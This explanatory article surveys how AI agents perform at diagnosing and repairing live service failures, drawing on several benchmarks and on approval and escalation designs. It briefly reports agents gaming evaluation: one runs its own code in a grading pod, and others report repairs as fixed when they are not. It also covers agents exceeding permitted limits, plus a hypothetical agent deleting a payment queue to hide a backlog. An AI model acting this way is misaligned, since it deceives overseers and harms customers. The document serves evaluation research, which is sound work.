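# How reliable AI agents are at incident response and other long operational work, and how to compare them with people

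## What does incident response involve, and what counts as reliable?

Incident response means noticing when a running computer service fails unexpectedly, restoring it and working out why it failed. At companies with large online services, this is the job of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the services available and take turns on call so that someone can answer an alert at any hour. Companies and researchers now give parts of the job to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model queries a log, reads the result, picks the next query and, in some set-ups, changes the running system. How far anyone can rely on these agents depends on what the work demands. Most of those demands appear in a fairly ordinary incident.

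### One incident, from change to follow-up

In a hypothetical online shop, the checkout, customer accounts and order tracking services share one database. Opening a database connection is slow, so the services borrow connections from a fixed pool of open ones and return them after use. At 14:00, another team ships a configuration change that cuts the pool from 200 connections to 40 to save memory. Nothing goes wrong for six minutes, because early-afternoon traffic needs only about 35 connections. Then traffic increases and requests start to queue for a free connection. Checkout times out and resends its requests, which makes the queue longer.

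Detection depends on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* lists metrics, which are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate; logs, which are timestamped messages; and traces, which follow a single request through every service it passes. Engineers also pick a few service level indicators, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as quantitative measures of some aspect of the service, commonly latency, error rate and availability. A service level objective is a target value for an indicator, for example that 99% of the shop's checkout requests succeed within a second. At 14:08 all three services miss their objectives, and three alerts reach the engineer on call.

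Triage means deciding how bad a problem is, which alerts belong together and who should deal with them. At 14:11 the engineer opens one incident for all three alerts, since the services share a database and went wrong within a minute of each other, and rates it severe because customers cannot pay. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises making the system work as well as it can before looking for the cause, much as a pilot in an emergency first flies the plane. So the engineer switches off order tracking, which leaves more connections for checkout, and some payments go through again. This is mitigation, an action that restores service fully or partly, whether or not it removes the fault.

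The engineer then looks for the cause. The database accepts a direct login with checkout's own credentials, so it isn't refusing connections, and its processors are nearly idle, so it doesn't seem overloaded. The pool's metrics show 40 of 40 connections in use and several hundred requests waiting. Google observes that a working system tends to keep working until something changes it, so the engineer reads the list of recent changes and at 14:19 finds the new limit.

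That limit is the root cause, the timeouts are symptoms, and the lost sales are the impact. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in this field, defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. The definition is practical but slightly arbitrary. The afternoon traffic was just as necessary to the failure, since a limit of 40 would have done no harm at night, but an operator has little control over traffic.

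At 14:21 the engineer rolls the change back. Two minutes later the pool has its 200 connections again and the error rate drops. Restarting the services might also have lowered the error rate for a few minutes, but it would have left the fault in place. During the outage, 18,000 payment confirmations piled up in a queue. Sending them all at once could exhaust the pool again, so the engineer lets them through slowly. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when both the service objective and the queues behind it are back in an acceptable state. The shop meets that standard at 14:41, when the queue is empty and order tracking is on again. Verification, the check that all of this holds under normal traffic, takes another ten minutes. Follow-up takes days and includes a written postmortem, an alert on pool usage, and a rule that rejects limits below peak demand.

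Papers divide this sequence differently. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud incidents, has four stages (detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation), while Zhao and colleagues have six, including separate stages for locating the faulty component and for learning afterwards. Good work at one stage may still not provide what the next stage needs. For example, an agent that names the database as the cause of the shop's incident has narrowed the search but hasn't found a change that anyone can roll back.

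Incident response can be measured by time to detect, time to locate and time to repair. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which faults keep arriving in a live system, measures all three from the moment the fault enters the system. Time to detect ends at the first incident report that contains one of the fault's alerts, time to locate at the first correct location, and time to repair at the first verified repair. Measured this way, the shop's engineer detects the fault in 11 minutes and locates it in 19. The time to repair is 23 minutes if a normal error rate is enough, or 41 if the backlog must also be cleared. A company that starts timing at the first alert would record repair times of 15 or 33 minutes for the same event, which is one of several reasons to be careful with average repair times.

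### What changes when an agent takes the shift

The model interacts with the shop's systems through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If the harness at the shop didn't provide access to the list of recent changes, even an excellent model would have to guess about the pool.

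Most of the live systems used to test these agents run on Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker machines that run the application in units called pods, plus a control plane that manages them.

### How the work differs from writing code to a specification

Much of the evidence about capable agents comes from coding tests, and it does not carry over easily to incident response. In the widely used SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a reported issue from a Python project. Anthropic explains that a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The code doesn't change while the agent reads it, and anyone can discard a bad edit.

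The engineer at the shop has less evidence to work with. Monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces, average their metrics over time and stamp events with clocks that disagree. If nobody had set up metrics for the pool, the reading of 40 out of 40 would not exist, and the engineer could not recover it by reasoning. In the view of Zhao and colleagues, an agent in that position has two honest options, which are to take another measurement or to report that the evidence does not distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

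The system also keeps changing during the investigation. Many services start extra copies of themselves when load rises. At the shop, every new copy of checkout would compete for the same 40 connections, so the system's state at 14:15 differs from its state at 14:10 even though nobody has touched anything. The investigator's actions change the system too. In an example from Google, an engineer turns on verbose logging to study a slow service, but the logging slows the service further, and it becomes hard to tell whether the original problem or the logging is causing the delay. Stronger actions do more damage. Restarting the database, for example, would free every connection but also cut off every payment in progress.

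Incident response also has no test suite to run at the end, so people who build benchmarks have to write one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 repair tasks on live applications, measures errors and latency under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent stops. It also restarts the affected service, or sets off the fault's trigger again, to test whether the repair holds. On a real shift, nobody has written a check for the particular failure, so the responder has to decide what "recovered" means.

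A correct fix can also come too late. Tian and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, identified the right service. It then tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52, but the fault was due to end at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. The same answer would have passed a coding test with a loose time limit.

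The contrast is a matter of degree, since a lot of programming starts from vague requirements and some incidents end in a code fix. But a high score on well-specified coding tasks is weak evidence that the same agent would have noticed those 18,000 unsent confirmations.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls an agent reliable may mean that it usually succeeds, that it gives the same result on every run, that its failures do no harm, or that it stops or hands over when it should. An agent can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, and this happens more often than one might expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. It treats the success rate as a separate measure.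 Operators need that measure too, if only because an agent that never fixes anything can be perfectly consistent.

Their formula for consistency of outcomes shows why. If p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of one task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts at ten different incidents. One always repairs the same five and never the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for every incident and it scores 1. The other repairs each of the ten on half of its attempts, so p is ½ and it scores 0. The shop could already use the consistent agent by sending it only pool failures and the four other kinds of incident it can handle. It couldn't choose incidents this way for the inconsistent agent, whose chance of repairing the same incident k times in a row (pass^k) shrinks quickly as k grows. More capable models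 do not seem to be reliably more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones on consistency, although they tested general assistant tasks and customer service, which are quite different from operations.

The harm an agent does has to be measured separately from its success rate. Suppose an agent restores the shop in 18 of 20 replays of the incident. In one of its two failures it writes a report that blames the network, and the engineer loses five minutes. In the other it empties the payment queue to make the backlog disappear, and thousands of customers never receive a confirmation. A success rate of 90% counts those two failures as equal, and a verifier that checks only the length of the queue would count the second as a success. Rabanser and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and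 they report the result apart from their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, and it adds recoverability to the list of things to measure for systems that act on the world.

An agent also has to judge when to stop, and it can make the right repair but still fail by stopping too early or too late. At 14:23 the shop's error rate is back to normal and the alerts are about to clear, but an agent that stops then will leave the backlog in place. Fu and colleagues recorded 1,638 attempts in which the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, and 672 of them still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered, for instance because a queue was still draining or damage from the fault remained.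 Nearly all the others failed a safety check, in some cases because the agent kept going after repairing a connection pool and raised it above its permitted limit. An agent must also finish the follow-up work, or the shop's order-tracking page will still be off the next morning. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of infrastructure repairs, found that agents often restored function but left later obligations unresolved.

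To hand over the right incidents, an agent must recognise which ones it is likely to get wrong. This requires discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on the incidents it will solve than on the ones it will not. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, is not enough. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every incident and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which incidents to pass to a person.

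### Which actions may an agent take without approval?

This matters because someone has to set an agent's permissions before an alert fires. Rabanser and colleagues note that if nobody can predict which tasks an agent will fail, a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts on its own. A wrong diagnosis wastes minutes when a person reviews each step, but without that review the wrong action affects customers.

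The risk of an action also depends on when it is taken. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out that moving traffic away from a group of machines can be safe under normal conditions but dangerous at a regional peak. Google's agent for responding to alerts needs human approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents. If a safety check finds a raised risk score, the system no longer lets the agent act alone and sends the request to a person. When the agent cannot find the root cause, it escalates to an engineer and passes on its notes.

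At the shop, an agent with access rights can read telemetry without further approval. Switching off order tracking is easy to undo, so an agent with a decent record could perhaps do it alone. Rolling back a configuration change may be less safe than it looks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that where changes arrive quickly, a software rollback can also remove fixes that others have shipped since. Only a person should empty a queue of payments, whatever the agent's success rate.

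Scales for this kind of authority number their levels differently. Level 2 in Zhao and colleagues' scheme is an agent that may only read, while Google's level 2 agent carries out changes once a person approves them. On the survey's own scale, 14 of the 22 language-model systems it audited only gave advice, and six investigated without changing anything. The other two could alter the system within tight limits, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

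## Can AI agents find the cause of a failure in recorded data?

Diagnosis is the easiest part of incident response to test, because the test does not need a running system. Researchers record the telemetry around a failure whose cause they know. An agent searches the recording and names a cause, and a program checks the answer against the known cause. Scores on such tests have risen a lot. In early 2025 the best agent solved 11% of the cases in one benchmark, and in late 2026 the best agents name the faulty component in more than 85% of the cases in another. Better models explain part of the difference, as do harnesses that restrict agents less and a more lenient definition of a correct answer.

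### How researchers build the test

Most of the known causes come from fault injection, the practice of deliberately breaking a test system in a known way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the 754 cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* this way, using two demonstration applications, Online Boutique (a shop with 11 services) and TrainTicket (a ticket seller with 41). They ran both on a real Kubernetes cluster and checked that each fault had produced the intended symptoms, because Kubernetes' own recovery mechanisms can hide a fault. They then ran every diagnostic query that the benchmark supports and stored the results, about 600 per case for Online Boutique and 1,700 for TrainTicket. During a test, the agent chooses its own queries and the software returns the stored results. Other benchmarks give the agent the raw files and let it search them with code.

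Recorded data gives every agent the same evidence. A live system can't guarantee this, because the same fault may unfold differently each time. Anyone can also rerun a recorded case later, often for a few cents.

The main drawback of recorded data is that the agent can't change the system. With a recording of the connection-pool incident, an agent could have found the faulty limit, but it could not have rolled it back or taken a measurement that wasn't already stored. Tests on recorded data usually don't test detection either, because the agent learns at the start that something failed and roughly when. Of the four recorded-data benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only *ORCA-bench* (Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes cases without any fault, which make up 195 of its 1,079 cases. The weakest model on that benchmark invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

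### Early scores and strict marking

The 11% comes from *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 335 failures in a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of telemetry. The data came from an annual competition, and three engineers removed the failures whose labelled cause they could not confirm from the telemetry. In a typical case, the agent learns that the market had one failure between 09:00 and 09:30 on a given date, and it must name the faulty component and the reason. Here the component is a particular copy of the shipping service, and the reason is an overload of disk reads. Other cases also ask for the start time, or ask for only one of the three elements. The prompt lists all the possible components and reasons, but the agent gets the point only if every requested element is right.

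Claude 3.5, the best model at the time, solved 5.4% of the cases when Xu and colleagues gave it the 53 kinds of metric that engineers had picked as useful from 1,263. It solved 11.3% with RCA-agent, a harness in which one agent plans the investigation and another writes and runs Python code to search the files. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with RCA-agent, scoring 2.7% compared with 7.2% with the hand-picked metrics, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025).

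These figures are out of date. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on OpenRCA, about three times the early record, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

ITBench-AA, a set of 59 cases from IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is strict in a different way. An agent loses credit for naming extra causes, even if it also names the true one. According to the launch post on Hugging Face, blaming a symptom or the tool that injected the fault counts as a false positive. This rule seems sensible, since an on-call engineer has to check every extra suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch with 47%. Longer investigations did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while Gemma 4 31B took 58 turns and scored 37% at about a sixteenth of the cost.

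### A general coding agent against purpose-built ones

Researchers have built many agents specifically for diagnosis, usually by writing part of the investigation into the harness as fixed steps. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this still helps by comparing five such agents with three simple harnesses on 90 cases from eight public datasets. The first harness sends the model a single package of evidence and asks for an answer. The second lets the model write its own database queries. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which received the case files, a description of the task and six rules, such as a ban on using the network. A case counted as solved if the first component the agent listed was a true root cause.

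Averaged over the models it ran on, Codex solved 77.2% of the cases, and the best purpose-built agent, Flow-of-Action, solved 53.3%. However, the two averages cover different models, because Codex ran on two of the three mid-tier models and Flow-of-Action on all three. The fairer comparison is within each model:

| Model | Codex | Database queries | Single call | Best purpose-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
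| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 68.5% | 60.4% | 54.4% (Flow-of-Action and RCAgent) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 63.3% (RCA-Agent) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 71.1% | 60.0% | 46.7% (Flow-of-Action) |

So Codex still leads, by about 14 points with one model and 22 with the other. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex reached 87.0%. The best method without a language model was a statistical rule that looks for metrics rising far above normal, and it solved 38.9%.

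One of the 90 cases shows how fixed steps can go wrong. A shop's inventory service had become unreachable. It logged no errors because no requests reached it, while the cart service, which depends on it, logged hundreds of refused connections. Codex wrote code to compare every component before and during the failure, found the refused connections and correctly identified inventory as the cause. Flow-of-Action, which works from written procedures, had matched the case to a general one with no step for reading logs, and it blamed cart. Another purpose-built agent, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert and also blamed cart. It looked only at the calls each service received, so it could not detect that inventory had stopped receiving them.

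This does not establish that fixed steps hold the purpose-built agents back. Flow-of-Action normally selects its procedure from an alert that names the type of fault. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away the answer. They also rebuilt three of the five agents from published descriptions, and did not test whether removing the fixed steps improves any agent. Among the purpose-built agents, those with a smaller share of fixed steps were not consistently more accurate. Still, anyone who builds a diagnosis agent has good reason to compare it with a plain coding agent first.

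Accuracy also varied between runs of the same set-up. Three runs of Codex on GPT-6 Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases, so relying on a single run with a weaker model could put two close set-ups in the wrong order. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the three runs differed by about one percentage point at most. Neither speed nor cost seems to be a major obstacle. The database-query harness on Sol took 45 seconds and cost about eight cents per case, and it solved 85.6% of the cases in its first run. Codex on Luna cost less than one cent per case.

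Claims from 2025 that language models could not diagnose failures applied to the models and harnesses of that time and no longer hold. But the rise from 11% to 87% overstates the progress, because Bi and colleagues gave credit for naming the component alone, without the reason or the time, and excluded cases in which they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. On the fourteen of their cases that come from OpenRCA, Codex named the right component first in 65.5% of its attempts. RCA-Agent, the harness behind the old record, did so in 21.4%, averaged over a slightly different set of models. The statistical rule solved 57.1% of the same cases. Fourteen cases are very few, but these results suggest that naming the component is much easier than answering OpenRCA's full question.

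### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having confirmed it. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that a complete investigation of each case must establish, three on average, and every stored query result that would establish each one. A case counts as closed if the agent's queries returned results that establish all of its facts. The evidence closure rate is the share of cases that are closed, whether or not the agent's final answer was right.

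In one of the shop's cases, no traffic reached the currency service's pods. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to pods whose labels match a filter called a selector, and this service's selector required a label that its pods did not have. To complete the investigation, an agent must establish that the service has no pods behind it (M1). It must also read either the selector (M2) and the pods' labels (M3) separately, or a configuration file that contains both (M4). Wang and colleagues write this condition as M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)], where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". They also give partial credit for coverage, averaging over parts joined by "and" and taking the higher score among parts joined by "or". An agent that establishes M1 and M2 but never looks at the labels does not meet the condition, but it gets (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75 for coverage.

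With a simple harness that lets the model alternate between reasoning and queries, GPT-5 named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of the shop's cases but closed only 39%. In 33.1% of all cases it was right without complete evidence, which is about half of its correct diagnoses. The figure for TrainTicket was 29.4%. (Fu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 0.76 and a closure rate of 0.38 from the same benchmark, but its latest version replaces those results.)

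To check whether the list of required facts was too narrow, Wang and colleagues read 100 of these correct but open investigations from three models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log line or event without tracing it back to the faulty setting. In 22, the evidence still fitted more than one cause and the agent had guessed. Only five had established the cause in a valid way that the list didn't include.

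This matters to an on-call engineer who has to act on the diagnosis. In one TrainTicket case, an agent correctly reported that the login service was using the wrong database port. It had confirmed that port 34001 refused connections, but it never looked up the port the database actually used, 3306, which the engineer would have had to find before fixing anything. A lucky guess is worse, because the same symptoms may have a different cause next time and the report will be worded just as confidently. An experienced engineer might also act on a telling log line, especially if the action is easy to undo, so leaving some checks undone isn't always poor work, but someone then has to do them. Even a well-supported diagnosis does not guarantee a good repair. In *R2Act* (Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Fu and colleagues cite, between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received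 an invalid recovery action.

The harness has a large effect here too. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several harnesses with the same limit on diagnostic queries. On the shop, replacing the simple harness with Codex raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.86 and closure from 0.68 to 0.83, but used slightly more than twice as many tokens. On TrainTicket, the same change raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67 and closure from 0.38 to 0.81. Since closure with Codex was 14 percentage points higher than accuracy on TrainTicket, the agent collected all the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion in at least 14% of cases.

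### How diagnoses go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed catalogue of mistakes. The researchers ran 48,000 scenarios with six open-weight models. To isolate the models' reasoning, they supplied ready-made alerts and a map of the system instead of raw telemetry. They then used GPT-5 to label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in a sample of 3,073 transcripts.

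Four kinds of reasoning failure were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when one of these failures was present. This is only a correlation, and difficult cases may well cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

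The accuracy figures are a poor guide to current agents. The models, which include Llama 3.3, Command R+ and two versions of Qwen 3, date from 2024 and 2025, and the smallest has only 3 billion parameters. The best of them got the component and fault type right on its first guess in 31% of cases on one dataset and in 3.5% on OpenRCA's market cases. These models were rarely more accurate when they investigated step by step than when they got all the alerts in a single call, and the smallest ones were less accurate. Bi and colleagues found the opposite with models from 2026, as the table above shows.

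The kinds of mistake agents make have changed less than their scores. Wang and colleagues saw agents fixate on the component with the most obvious symptoms, or stop after checking one plausible explanation. On TrainTicket, agents often blamed the services that reported database errors when the shared database itself was at fault. Some mistakes came from the agent's own queries. For example, an agent might test a connection on the wrong port and then treat the refusal as a symptom of the incident. In tests by Bi and colleagues, when the fault lay in a host machine, agents mentioned the right machine in 85–90% of runs but mostly blamed a program running on it.

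Agents still struggle to diagnose slow performance when there is no explicit error. In TrainTicket's hardest group of cases, injected delays, packet loss and overload leave the services looking healthy. GPT-5 solved none of these cases with the simple harness, although it solved 89% of the medium group. The best of the eleven models solved 29% of the hardest group.

### Which system does the score come from?

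Benchmarks usually rank agents by an average over several systems, but a company runs one particular system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, examined when it is safe to rely on such an average. They reran 16 statistical and causal diagnosis methods on 11 systems or traffic scenarios. They did not test language-model agents, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

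A method with a higher average score can still do worse on some systems. Suppose method A beats method B by 40, 30 and −10 points on three systems. Its average lead is 20 points, but a company with the third system should choose B. The standard deviation of the lead is about 26 points, which is larger than the average lead. If the leads were 18, 20 and 22 points, the average would still be 20, but the standard deviation would be 2. Hu and colleagues compared published methods in this way. Of 15 average leads that were larger than their standard deviation, 14 held on every system. Of eight that were smaller, six reversed on at least one system.

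In Cloud-OpsBench, which model did better depended on the application. With the simple harness, GPT-5 scored 0.68 on both applications, while GLM-5.1 scored 0.78 on the shop and 0.53 on TrainTicket. GPT-5 is slightly ahead on average, but a team whose system resembles the shop would do better with GLM-5.1. Giving models examples of earlier successful investigations with similar symptoms also helped on only one application. When Wang and colleagues did this with three models, average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the shop but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on TrainTicket.

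A score can also depend on details that leaderboards don't show. Hu and colleagues found that one method, CausalRCA, failed under a newer version of a software library without giving an error message. It returned the columns of its input table in their original order as its ranking of suspected causes.

A deeper problem is that many of the systems are demonstrations. Riddell and colleagues trace OpenRCA's market system, which supplies 148 of the benchmark's 335 cases, to Online Boutique, a small demo shop that several other benchmarks also use. A high score on Online Boutique is only modest evidence of how well an agent would do on a company's own system, which has years of undocumented changes behind it.

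OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test that OpenAI describes in the system cards it publishes with new models, avoids this problem by using real bottlenecks from inside the company. Each one delayed a project by at least a day. The problems were therefore serious, but the length of the delay doesn't measure how long a person needs to find the cause. It may include time spent waiting for a colleague, rerunning a long job or testing the fix, and several people may have worked on the problem at once.

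## Can AI agents repair a live system, and does the repair last?

Agents can repair many failures in live test systems, but the share they repair depends on what counts as a repair. On SREGym, a 2026 benchmark that checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, the best agent repaired 78.5% of the failures. On Incident-Arena, which also restarts the service and checks what else the agent changed, the best set-up passed 64.3% of its trials, and the average across all set-ups was 38%. The benchmarks also differ in tasks and models, so the stricter checks explain only part of the gap. But in Incident-Arena's records, agents often carried out the right repair and still failed the trial.

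### How a live test works

To set up a live test, researchers deploy a healthy application on a Kubernetes cluster, along with the monitoring tools an on-call engineer would have. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses demonstration applications, including a social network, a hotel booking site and TrainTicket. Fu and colleagues use two real open-source products, one for online shops and one for business administration, and a chat application they built to resemble Slack. They measure each application's latency and error rate while it is healthy, and the verifier later uses these figures as its limits.

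A load generator then sends requests like those from users, because many faults, such as the online shop's limit of 40 connections, do no harm without load. In Microsoft's *AIOpsLab*, an older live benchmark, the generator can imitate daily cycles of activity and use a model trained on production traffic.

Next, a program injects the fault. In Incident-Arena, this may be a wrong setting, a bug in the application's code, or a problem that develops while the application runs. In 15 of the 20 tasks, the symptoms appear only under load. Some benchmarks inject a symptom instead, such as dropped network packets. Clark and colleagues object that the only real repair in that case is to switch off the tool that drops the packets. They prefer to create actual defects, such as a wrong port number or a disk that returns read errors.

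The agent receives a short description of the problem and a set of tools. In AIOpsLab, it proposes one action at a time, and a program called the orchestrator checks the action, runs it and returns the result. SREGym lets the agent run commands directly on the cluster and requires only that it submit a diagnosis and later report that it has finished. Incident-Arena gives the agent narrower permissions and one hour. When the agent reports that the repair is complete, or the time runs out, the verifier examines the system.

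### What the verifier accepts as a repair

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears. The other three benchmarks use different criteria, and the difference matters in the shop's incident. Suppose an agent raises the limit from 40 to 200 connections in the running services but leaves it at 40 in the configuration file.

| Benchmark | A repair passes if | The shop's temporary fix |
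|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | every service is up | passes |
| ITBench | the alert clears | passes |
| SREGym | the fault is gone and the system is healthy | probably passes |
| Incident-Arena | the service stays within its limits under fresh traffic, and the repair is safe and durable | fails |

The shop's services were up throughout the incident, so the system would have met AIOpsLab's criterion before the agent did anything. After the repair, customers can pay again, so the alerts clear. SREGym's verifier would find a limit of 200 in force and a high rate of successful requests, although a check written for this fault might also read the file. Incident-Arena's verifier restarts the services, which then load the old limit from the file. Requests start to queue again, and the repair fails. On a real shift, the same thing would happen at the next restart.

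Repairs like this are common. In 782 of Incident-Arena's failed trials, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not last through a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. Alerts are especially easy to clear without a repair. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that only restarts pods clears the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

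Fu and colleagues group their checks into two gates. The outcome gate covers the service's behaviour under traffic, and the safety gate covers durability, protected data and which settings the agent may change. A trial must pass both, and 1,236 of the 3,000 trials passed exactly one. A benchmark with only one of these gates would have counted hundreds of failed repairs as successes.

### How researchers test the verifier

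A strict verifier can still be wrong, so Fu and colleagues check it in two ways on every task. It must pass a known good repair carried out by a script, and it must fail an agent that does nothing. In the reported experiment, all 20 tasks met both conditions, with each check run once per task. None of the twelve other benchmarks in their comparison has a stated requirement like this for every task. AIOpsLab's criterion would fail the second check in the shop's incident, because an agent that did nothing would pass.

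These two runs cover only the extremes, so they can't show that the verifier rejects a bad repair that looks good. To test that, Fu and colleagues built a version of one task that nobody could solve, in which a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, and the verifier rejected all 11 reports. Each time, the agent had tested the database with a write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. An engineer who tests a fix only once could make the same honest mistake.

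A verifier can also wrongly reject a good repair because it differs from the expected one. There is less evidence about this error, but it is fairly encouraging. In one task, 27% of trials passed, though the agent carried out all the actions in the reference repair in only 3%, so the verifier accepts at least some alternatives. It may still be too strict in other cases. The agent can't see the checks and gets only short instructions, so it may break a limit that the company's own engineers would know about.

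Agents also attack weak verifiers. An early version of the tasks left out information that the agent needed to submit its work, and Claude Opus 5 responded by running its own code in the grading pod.

Language models are poor at detecting this kind of behaviour after the fact. When four models judged the same 2,272 Incident-Arena trials for signs of cheating, one flagged 15% and another 68%. Models do better with narrow questions. SREGym uses a model to grade written diagnoses with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100. Both benchmarks use ordinary programs to judge the repair itself.

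### Background noise and failures that sustain themselves

SREGym has 90 problems. Of these, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 are new problems with similar faults, and 13 are new problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lack. Each agent had three runs per problem, with a limit of 30 minutes. In some runs the framework also injected noise by picking two brief disturbances at random every five minutes. These disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and restarts, were unrelated to the failure and went away on their own.

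| Agent and model | Diagnosis, quiet / noisy | Repair, quiet / noisy | Both correct, quiet / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

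The highest diagnosis score (72.6%) and the highest repair score (78.5%) came from different agents, and no agent succeeded at both tasks in more than 60.7% of its runs. Clark and colleagues attribute the high repair rate of Stratus, a purpose-built operations agent, to its ability to undo a failed change and try again.

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because agents tend to treat the first plausible anomaly as the incident. In one problem, a service in an online shop was missing the setting for the shopping cart's address. Stratus noticed an unusually low memory limit on a different service, changed it, and never found the missing setting. Codex followed the failing cart requests to the right service and restored the address.

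Some of the new problems are metastable failures, in which an overload continues after its trigger has gone. In the hotel application, Clark and colleagues set requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times. They then sent 3,000 requests per second and briefly slowed the processors. Requests timed out, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the processors had recovered. Agents usually found the visible part of such a failure, such as the retry setting, but none identified both of the conditions that together sustained it. Stratus and Claude Code also misdiagnosed a disk that returned read errors. In all six runs, three each, they blamed the application's error handling and never suggested examining the disk.

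Agents did much worse on these new kinds of failure. Without noise, the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair fell from 63.7% on the older problems to 17.9% on the new ones for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code, and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex. The paper summarises the differences as "up to 40%", though the largest is 46 percentage points. The exact sizes are uncertain because each agent's score on the 13 new problems comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code scored higher on the new problems with noise (48.7%) than without it, which is hard to explain except by chance.

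The older problems have become fairly easy. In early 2025, GPT-4o cleared the alert in 11.4% of its attempts at ITBench's 42 incidents (Jha and colleagues), and an agent called Flash solved 59% of AIOpsLab's tasks, some of which required only detection or diagnosis (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, *AIOpsLab*, 2025). A year later, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3% of the problems that SREGym took from the two benchmarks, under a stricter check. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table above, so its scores probably understate what agents can do now.

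### The right fix and a failed repair

Incident-Arena (Fu et al., October 2026) tested more recent models and ran more trials. It tested ten pairs of model and harness on 20 tasks, with three attempts at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness scored highest, at 64.3%, on its second-highest level of effort, though a task-by-task grid in the same paper shows 60% for that set-up. Averaged over all levels, Astra passed 59.0% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 54.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 44.0%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so the order of the top models is not settled.

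The agents quickly found the right place to act. They took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes and usually took the remaining ones soon afterwards. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of those trials (59%) passed. When the agent did not complete the reference repair, 5.5% of trials passed.

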